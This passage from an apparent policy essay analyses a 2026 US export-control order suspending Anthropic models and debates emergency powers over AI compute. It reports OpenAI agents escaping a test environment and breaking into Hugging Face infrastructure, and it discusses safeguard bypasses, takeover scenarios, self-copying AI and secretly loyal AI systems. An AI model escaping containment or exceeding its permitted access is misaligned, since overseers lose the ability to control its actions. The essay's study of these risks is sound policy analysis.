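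Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter three days after the launch.

Talks began almost at once, and Anthropic's engineers met officials nearly every day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly stayed out of the negotiations, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Fortune (2026)). On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and he let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it too, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the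 next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown officials a serious flaw in the safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In the letter itself, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

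Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known weaknesses in software. It later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. Anthropic also denied that it had turned down a real chance to cooperate. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Anthropic said officials gave it 90 minutes and no technical details.

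The two accounts are partly compatible. Officials may have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company may have declined because it couldn't examine the claim in 90 minutes. Whether refusing was reckless depends mostly on how serious the flaw was.

On that point the public evidence favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company ran the tests on rival models and chose the outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Stronger evidence comes from a New York Times report, cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. This is secondhand, but officials had little reason to volunteer it if it was false.

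The government did not publish an assessment that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him, he said that another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

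Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 would miss part of the problem. Anthropic said that nobody in the government had raised this with it.

Hoefer argues that the real disagreement is over what should trigger a control. The government could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, or only one that gives attackers something they can't already get elsewhere. Anthropic's defense assumes the narrower test. The best argument for the broader one is that a dangerous ability can't be recalled once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. That argument supports moving quickly on a new ability, but it is a weak reason to shut down one model when attackers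 can get the same help from a competing one.

### How export law reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers physical goods and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order could therefore apply to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco, but it did not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

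Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department normally keeps these letters secret, but the public learned of this one from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

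Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

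The regulation covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide license requirement on these grounds has no precedent. A Russian officer could evade a ban on Russian users by signing up under a French name, which a defender could cite as a reason to restrict all foreigners, but the officer could evade that wider restriction too by using an American name.

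### Weights, outputs and access

The legal argument changes with what exactly the government was trying to control.

Model weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put some weights on the control list, under a rule that Trump's Commerce Department moved to rescind in May 2025. But customers never receive the weights of Fable 5, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

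*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, arguing that a foreign-national ban shuts most engineers at American labs out of their own best models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. That is probably an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, and the order didn't cover them.

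The government could instead treat certain answers as exports. For example, code that a model writes for a cyberattack may be information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any category of answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone develop.

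This theory would also support only a narrower order. Most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons, so a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters can't reliably stop the few dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that reliable.

Lutnick's order applied to any foreign access to the running models, and this is where its legal basis is weakest. A user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. According to the Harvard Law Review, "theoretical or potential access" to a technology also doesn't count as releasing it under the bureau's later guidance.

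The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, access starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, whose source code people can sometimes reconstruct, with much effort, from the version that a computer runs. But the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. Distillation also takes far more questions than a normal customer asks, so it justifies limiting heavy use better than it justifies banning all foreigners.

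Many in Congress apparently thought the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The sponsors of the Senate version had said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick (2025)). Five months after the House vote, the department acted as though it had this power, although the bill had not become law.

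### What the absence of a declared emergency meant

Lutnick could act without the president declaring an emergency because the 2018 Act is ordinary, permanent law. The order rested on a cabinet secretary's finding of unacceptable risk instead of a president's proclamation. None of the limits in the National Emergencies Act or IEEPA, such as publication, reports to Congress and yearly renewal, therefore applied. The license requirement was to last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

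A yearly deadline would not have affected an order that lasted 18 days. Publication would have mattered more, because users and legislators could have read the legal grounds on the first day. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might also have mattered, since a judge had relied on it in 2020 to block the TikTok ban.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the administration used export law because nothing else would have worked as quickly. IEEPA requires a foreign threat, so it applies awkwardly to an American company's product, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous medicine.

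The president could also have cited the 2019 emergency over foreign communications technology, as he did against TikTok. But according to the Harvard Law Review, that emergency concerns foreign products entering the country and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. It would be hard to classify France and Canada as adversaries.

### What a court could have reviewed

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion did. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, filed its case in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls. As a result, no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

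Legion would probably have lost. Courts usually review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them reject a decision that misreads the law or lacks good reasons, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from that review. Courts can still conduct "ultra vires" review, which asks whether an agency acted beyond its powers. The leading recent example is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

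Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and the Commerce Department had restricted exports to it over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. Changji argued that the Act didn't allow such a restriction on human rights grounds. The court held that a challenger must show that the agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough. The judges also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy, and they quoted an earlier comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, as well as the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute.

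This standard would weaken the best arguments against the June order. A judge could agree that chatting with a model isn't an export and still uphold the order, because the department's reading might be wrong without being flagrantly wrong. Many of the arguments also rest on the department's own regulations and past opinions, and the court doubted that a department's violation of its own rules would count at all. The Remote Access Security Act might not help either. Changji had pointed to a pending bill that would have added the power it said was missing, but the court refused to infer a prohibition from a bill that hadn't become law.

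A procedural claim might have had a better chance. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that the order didn't need one. If the process is also mandatory for interim controls, skipping it could be a clear violation that a court can correct. Users could also have argued that the order violated their right to receive information, since Congress excluded review under one statute but did not exclude constitutional claims.

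### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. They had used it for at most three days, and the company's other models kept working, so most users just went back to a slightly older product. The order was harder on companies with international teams. HSF Kramer reports that even after the models returned, Anthropic's revised privacy policy allowed it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

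Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which its approved users wanted to fix before attackers found them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions within two days. If Anthropic was right about rival models, the order took a strong tool from people who defend computer systems and very little from attackers.

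Foreign governments and companies had also been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Christakis points out that a French hospital's security team lost access because of its nationality, while the order did not cover an American criminal. French politicians from the far right to the far left called for less dependence on American technology, and Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on it can be "unplugged overnight". Some Europeans thought the shutdown was aimed at them. Christakis doubts this, because Americans lost the models too and the government seemed content with that.

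A week before the June 12 order, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on. Hendrix notes the awkward contrast with the order, which made an American company disable AI systems that allied governments depended on.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the damage to trust will be hard to repair. They point out that the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised that borders didn't limit access to it, which they see as a response to the order. Building a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order could have prompted the advertising but not the model's development. A foreign bank choosing a supplier might still find the advertisement persuasive.

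### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and it continued to do so after the order ended. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

Lutnick set out the broader terms in a letter of June 30. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

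Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would quickly tell the government about serious ways around the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work it was already doing voluntarily.

Congress had not required any of this from developers, though much of it is sensible and a legislature might well require it of all of them. The government obtained wider cooperation from Anthropic than Biden's reporting rule had required of the whole industry, partly by restricting the company's newest products until officials were satisfied. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of over $900 billion, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

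### How far the order was overreach

The order probably exceeded the department's legal power, at least in treating all use of a model as an export. If Christakis is right about the government's aim, the order also served a purpose outside export law. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. Export law gives them no obvious power to stop an American from using an American model at home, but the order led to a full withdrawal anyway because Anthropic couldn't separate its users.

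The procedure was poor even for an urgent case. Anthropic had no published standard to check its model against, and it got no hearing before the order or soon after. An attack in progress might justify acting first, but it would not explain why the company still had no written account of the evidence when the order arrived. Officials had worked with Anthropic on testing for weeks and knew whom to contact there.

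It is less clear that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the complaint came from Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic's success. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, though this was a request and not, like Anthropic's, an order with criminal penalties.

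In the government's favor, it restored access for the most important defenders after 14 days and lifted the order after 18. It did not restrict Anthropic's older models, negotiated almost daily, and allowed the company's foreign employees to return to Mythos 5 before most customers. Hungary, by contrast, renewed its emergency powers for years. Officials seem to have wanted a fix, and they withdrew the controls once they had one.

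That restraint depended on the people involved, because no rule required it. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If he had wanted to keep the models offline for a year, Anthropic could have asked Congress for a new law or sued under a standard that almost always favors the government.

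### The rules that followed

The June 2 executive order was still the government's main framework for new models when Kessler spoke to Congress in July. He expected more rules but didn't think more regulation necessarily meant more security. When a member asked what would happen if the next developer chose not to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

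That puts pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review. A developer can still skip it, but then risks a letter like Lutnick's on the day its model goes on sale. Taking part doesn't rule out such a letter, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and still received one. OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework.

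Members of both parties were uneasy at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a temporary control on any model above stated technical limits. Developers would then know in advance what might get a model restricted, and officials would have to treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike. The control would still not settle whether remote use is an export.

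The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap, but it was still pending at the end of June. It would give orders like Lutnick's a stronger legal basis, but it might not specify for developers which models are too dangerous for foreigners to use. Senator Sanders's much broader bill was still in committee in December 2026.

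## Would an AI emergency justify broad control of compute and information?

In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department took two frontier models offline within hours. Officials facing a worse danger might want broader powers, such as switching off every large data center or deciding what researchers may publish. The need for speed is a good reason to let them act first against one model or site, but a weaker reason for broad control, because most urgent measures are narrow.

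### The case for speed

Wasil, Smith and colleagues tested the US government's readiness for three hypothetical crises in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). In the first, a company uses an AI system to do much of its AI research, which speeds the work up about tenfold. The safety staff ask for a pause, but the executives refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. Within a few days to a few months, the system is far better at research than the best human scientists, and nobody at the company can properly check its work. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of such a system, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company posts a model's weights online, believing that its safeguards will hold. Within months someone finds an inexpensive way around them, and the model helps people make biological weapons.

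The government can do little after model weights are stolen or openly released, because nobody can recall the copies. Wasil and colleagues therefore want preparation for these two crises to focus mostly on prevention. They also warn that officials may have only days or weeks to respond to an emergency.

Legislation usually takes much longer. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in how people see its technology, but others also think that AI changes faster than the law.

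The three crises are invented, and Wasil and colleagues call the details of their AI takeover scenario quite unlikely. But some of the premises look more plausible than they did in 2024. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far from a takeover, but an hour's delay could matter in such an event.

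Legislatures can act quickly when they only have to approve or reject a decision. Congress ratified Roosevelt's bank closure within three days in 1933, and South Korea's National Assembly needed about two and a half hours to reject martial law. But legislatures are slow to write rules for something new. This suggests letting the executive act first and requiring the legislature to vote soon afterwards, rather than leaving the whole matter to the executive.

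Presidents can also claim to need speed when they merely want it. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) quotes Trump on declaring the border emergency in 2019: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." A useful test is whether anything irreversible would happen while legislators debated. It is hard to think of anything in the case of the border wall, but if someone is copying the weights of a dangerous model, the copies obviously might never be recovered.

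### Amodei's power to block a model

Amodei's essay appeared two days before the Commerce Department's letter. He compares frontier models to airplanes, which the government can ground if they fail safety tests. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen those three dangers. Amodei also asks for protection against political favoritism. He told ABC News that the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

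This would be a permanent regulatory power that doesn't require declaring an emergency. In the framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) suggests applying it to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could fine them, stop them from deploying further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

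Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency. One is to require it to sue for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could perhaps impose a temporary measure first, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another is to let the agency act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the risk.

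That last limit would make it hard for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it could also make them too slow. If someone discovers a way around a model's safeguards three days after its release, no evaluator's report will mention it yet. Anthropic presents the limits as options that legislators can combine, so legislators could drop this one for temporary measures and rely on the deadline instead. Another gap in the framework is that none of its listed remedies would stop a training run. In the first imagined crisis, the system becomes dangerous while the company is still using it internally.

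Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of protecting its lead. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, calling the plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The high thresholds weaken this charge because they exempt small developers. The charge is stronger when applied to the plan's effect on large companies that post their weights openly. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so it would probably be harder for such a model to pass than for one that runs only on its developer's servers. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the danger is real, and we can't judge that from Anthropic's motives.

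Amodei does not ask for broad control of compute. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He advises against adopting those measures early.

### "Emergency Powers for Good"

In the article "Emergency Powers for Good", Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend a wider use of emergency powers than most of their colleagues do. They point out that governments often use emergencies to change society permanently. The European Union, for example, used the crises of the early 2020s to roughly double its budget. Such measures by definition fail the usual legal test, which requires a measure to be necessary for, and proportionate to, a return to normal, but judges stretch the idea of proportionality to allow them.

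Chachko and Linos argue in Lawfare that judges should uphold an emergency measure, even a disproportionate one, if it follows a severe crisis, is transparent and time-limited, has broad political consensus behind it, and meets a stricter rule against discrimination. They conclude that the border wall and Biden's student debt relief fail this test. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because the president, the president-elect and leaders of both parties supported it.

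In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, a November 2024 reply from a libertarian advocacy group, Schmidt and Kimbrell argue that a crisis creates an artificial consensus, because frightened people rally behind the leader and opponents keep quiet so as not to look disloyal. The measure then outlasts the mood that made it popular. They also think the proposal stretches its own standard of consensus. The Senate had voted down a rescue of the car industry, Bush carried one out with money Congress had meant for financial institutions, and many Republicans objected. In their view, agreement between a departing president and the other party's leaders is not a consensus, and the Constitution already provides a test for one, which is passing a law. They call the proposal an argument for a benevolent dictator.

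Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, answer that their critics overlooked half of the test. Support from both parties only "puts a thumb on the scale", and a measure that falls hardest on vulnerable groups would fail even if every politician supported it. Time limits would keep a consensus based on fear from becoming permanent. They add that the test is meant for courts in stable democracies and would supplement existing legal limits.

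The critics are more convincing about the car industry. Chachko and Linos say that the consensus they describe is harder to achieve than ordinary legislation, but legislation had failed in their only successful American example. The reply about time limits isn't fully convincing either, because an industry transformed by a measure stays transformed after the legal authority expires.

Their test would also do little to restrain broad control of compute. An order to close every large data center would burden almost everyone, so the rule against discrimination might not prohibit it. Judges would have to rely mainly on consensus, at a moment when legislators were frightened and had little evidence except the government's. But the test also requires a severe crisis, so a court might reject an order meant to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't begun.

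The requirement to ask for the opposition's agreement is worth keeping. A president can telephone the opposition's leaders in an hour, so asking would rarely delay an order enough to matter. They might be wrong to refuse, but a court would learn something from the refusal. Orbán's two-thirds majority would not have satisfied this requirement, because it needed no support from the opposition.

### Which measures have to come within hours

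Much of the disagreement about emergency powers over AI arises because people discuss very different measures together. Six possible measures differ in how urgent they are, how narrowly officials can define them, and how much harm they would do in a false alarm.

| Measure | How soon it may be needed | How narrow it can be | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Before a thief copies them, possibly within hours | One developer's copies and the staff who can reach them | Slower work for some engineers |
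| Isolate one site | Minutes to hours, if an AI system is escaping or attacking from it | One data center, though it may have other customers | Those customers lose service |
| Suspend one model | Hours to days | One model, or one of its abilities | Users switch to another model |
| Pause one training run | Hours to weeks | One run at one company | Idle chips and a later release |
| Restrict publication | Before the details appear | One method, for a fixed number of weeks | Defenders and critics lack information |
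| Switch off all large compute | Hours if an AI system has spread to unknown sites, otherwise weeks or months | It can't be narrow | Hospitals, banks and many others lose services |

Wasil and colleagues' timetable fits this pattern. In the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control crisis, they would halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. These steps all concern one developer. The sweeping steps, such as nationalizing AI development or negotiating a treaty with China, come over the following weeks to years, so Congress has time to vote on them.

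Securing the weights should probably come first, since doing so unnecessarily does little harm, while a delay can do irreversible harm. Officials could disconnect the machines that store the weights from the internet and reduce the number of people with access.

Pausing a training run also loses little work, because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. The main cost is idle equipment. If a run uses 100,000 chips and each costs two dollars an hour, a day's pause wastes $4.8 million and a week's about $34 million. These figures are illustrative, but a government could afford to compensate the company for losses of this size, and having to pay would discourage officials from pausing runs without a good reason.

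The real exception is an AI system that has copied itself to many places. Officials might not know which data centers to isolate, and would then have to order a general shutdown quickly. That might still not work, because the order would not apply abroad or reach every smaller server that could run a copy. It would also switch off the AI tools that defenders would use to hunt for the copies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down such systems among the things that still need research. A president who claimed this power today would have the legal authority before anyone had a reliable way to use it.

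Competition is another reason for broad controls. If the government stops only one developer, rivals may take the lead, which is why the executives in the imagined crisis refuse to pause. A rule for every developer would solve that problem, at least within one country. But a race between companies normally lasts months or years, which gives legislators time to act, so it is a better argument for a law than for a decree. The case for relying on a law would weaken if AI really did make research ten times faster, because legislators would have much less time.

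Governments could also decide in advance what should trigger a response. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers there commit to specific precautions that would apply once tests showed that a model had a given dangerous ability. The paper compares this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Officials would then improvise less in an emergency, and companies would know what to expect.

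Officials often lack information more than anything else. In two of the three imagined crises, the company's employees notice the danger first. They may not know whom to tell, and an official who hears of it may not know whom to pass it on to. Reporting duties help with this, and they can apply without an emergency and don't stop anyone from speaking. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

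### A simple comparison of broad and narrow power

Suppose a government can choose between a narrow power, such as isolating one site, and a broad one, such as controlling all large compute. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe is coming and L the harm it would do if nobody acted. Broad power might prevent a larger share of that harm, and d is the difference between the two shares. Officials may also abuse either power. Broad power is then the better choice only if

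p × L × d > extra expected cost of abuse

These numbers are only illustrative, and harm is measured in arbitrary units. Suppose p is 0.1, L is 1,000, and broad power prevents an extra tenth of the harm. Suppose also that officials would abuse broad power with probability 0.2, causing 200 units of harm, and narrow power with probability 0.05, causing 50 units.

Gain from broad power: 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10

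Extra cost of abuse: (0.2 × 200) − (0.05 × 50) = 40 − 2.5 = 37.5

Narrow power is clearly better when L is 1,000. If the catastrophe would be ten times worse, with L at 10,000, the gain rises to 100 and broad power is better. The two are equal when L is 3,750. With L at 1,000, the government would need to be at least 37.5 percent sure that the catastrophe was coming for broad power to be as good as narrow power.

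The formula leaves out the disruption that even an honest government causes. Nine times out of ten in this example, there is no catastrophe, but the government shuts down the data centers anyway. If broad power causes 20 more units of disruption than narrow power, the break-even point for L rises to 5,750.

Broad controls could even prevent less harm than narrower ones. A general shutdown might hurt defenders more than attackers, and Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings on natural disasters suggest that stronger emergency powers don't always save lives.

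It also matters who estimates p. A government that wants the power has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and its opponents have an incentive to play it down. *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) describes how presidents declare emergencies despite serious disagreement about whether one exists. The problem isn't confined to one party, since the paper's examples include Democrats' calls for President Biden to declare an emergency over climate change.

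One remedy is to estimate the risks in advance. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but they would be harder to manipulate than a figure the White House produces on the day it wants to issue an order.

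A government can start by isolating one site and ask for wider powers if that doesn't work. This is usually the better course, as long as the failure becomes visible before the harm is irreversible.

### When the stakes are extinction

Some people who worry about AI think it could kill everyone. An L of 10 million represents that possibility. The probability of catastrophe drops to one in 10,000, and the other numbers stay the same.

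Gain from broad power: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 × 0.1 = 100

Broad power again scores better, 100 to 37.5, although the danger is very unlikely. With a large enough L, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any power. Officials would only have to show that nobody could rule out the danger.

The calculation goes wrong because it lets the harm from AI grow without limit while the cost of abuse stays at 200. Abuse of power can be catastrophic too, above all if it produces a government that nobody can ever remove. Suppose broad power raises the probability of a permanent dictatorship by r, and suppose for the moment that such a dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. The smaller costs of abuse hardly matter at this scale, and L appears on both sides:

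p × d × L > r × L, or simply p × d > r

The comparison no longer depends on the size of the catastrophe. If p and d are both 0.1, broad power is the worse choice when it adds more than one percentage point to the chance of permanent dictatorship. If p is one in 10,000 and d is still 0.1, that threshold falls to one in 100,000.

Many people would say extinction is much worse, since people living under a dictatorship can hope it will end. If permanent dictatorship is a tenth as bad, the limit in the first case rises from one percentage point to ten. Nobody can measure the ratio r precisely enough to settle the matter this way. But an official who argues only from extinction, or a critic who argues only from tyranny, leaves out half of the comparison.

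### How control of compute could keep a government in power

Most emergencies are unlikely to lead to a permanent dictatorship. The risk may be higher in an AI emergency, because the government could use what it takes control of to stay in office.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the main limits on presidents have been practical. One person can't supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an order, misread it or quietly resist. AI could do much of that supervision. A model trained on a president's speeches and decisions could check every memo against his wishes, including on subjects he had never thought about. Rozenshtein notes that the Trump administration has already used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email.

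The same technology could detect every minor violation of the law, so officials would no longer have to choose which ones to pursue. It could also flood public debate with personalized messages, or run military operations too secret and fast for Congress to follow. Rozenshtein thinks emergencies would speed all this up. In his example, a foreign attack on the power grid ends within 48 hours, but the surveillance the president set up to stop it stays in place. That is plausible, given that France wrote several of its emergency police powers into permanent law.

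Rozenshtein's lecture is too gloomy about the law in places. He said that courts defer almost automatically when a president mentions national security and an emergency, but four months later the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. His central point, that a leader who wanted to stay in power illegally has always needed many people to go along with it, holds up better. In Seoul, soldiers and police carried out their orders passively, which gave the National Assembly time to vote. Amodei makes the same point about a future army of autonomous drones, which might obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would refuse.

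In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, warn about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. An emergency order that put the country's largest data centers under the president could directly create the last of these dangers.

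Companies could seize power too. Wasil and colleagues include a coup by the leaders of an AI company among their further scenarios, and Amodei, who leads such a company, writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Leaving all compute in private hands is therefore also risky, which is a real argument for letting the state stop a company. In the comparison above, r should be the risk that government control adds minus the risk of a private seizure of power that it prevents.

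Stopping a company is much less dangerous than taking over its systems. A president who has taken the chips, the weights and the engineers might be able to use them against his opponents, which he can't do with a data center he has switched off. A law could allow officials to stop a company but forbid them to take over its systems. This would limit them little in a crisis, because nearly all the urgent steps involve stopping or securing something.

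The distinction no longer holds if officials stop some developers and spare others. A president who halted every large training run except a friendly company's, or the government's own, would create a monopoly. After the June order, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, whom Hendrix quotes, complained of "centralization of control over advanced computation". The order was too short and too limited to centralize control by itself, but a longer one with exemptions might.

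Nationalization would go furthest. Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalize AI development in a loss-of-control crisis, partly because private companies might not be able to protect model weights from a hostile state. That concern is legitimate, but a national project would also place the most capable systems under the same executive that had declared the emergency. The country would therefore need safeguards against misuse by those who control the project, as well as against theft.

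Even narrow emergency orders may do cumulative harm. If Frazier is right that fear of AI could normalize emergency powers, an order that looks harmless alone could make the next, broader one easier to issue, and anyone who weighs each order separately would miss this. An order to stop a thief from taking a model's weights would still be justified, but the risk is a reason to write such narrow powers, with their limits, into ordinary law beforehand, so that a president can't use their absence to justify broader ones.

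LawAI recommends a similar approach, which it calls "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal authority they might need later. The drawback is that a legal power created for a future catastrophe is available immediately, including to presidents its drafters would not have trusted with it.

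## Which safeguards have held in practice

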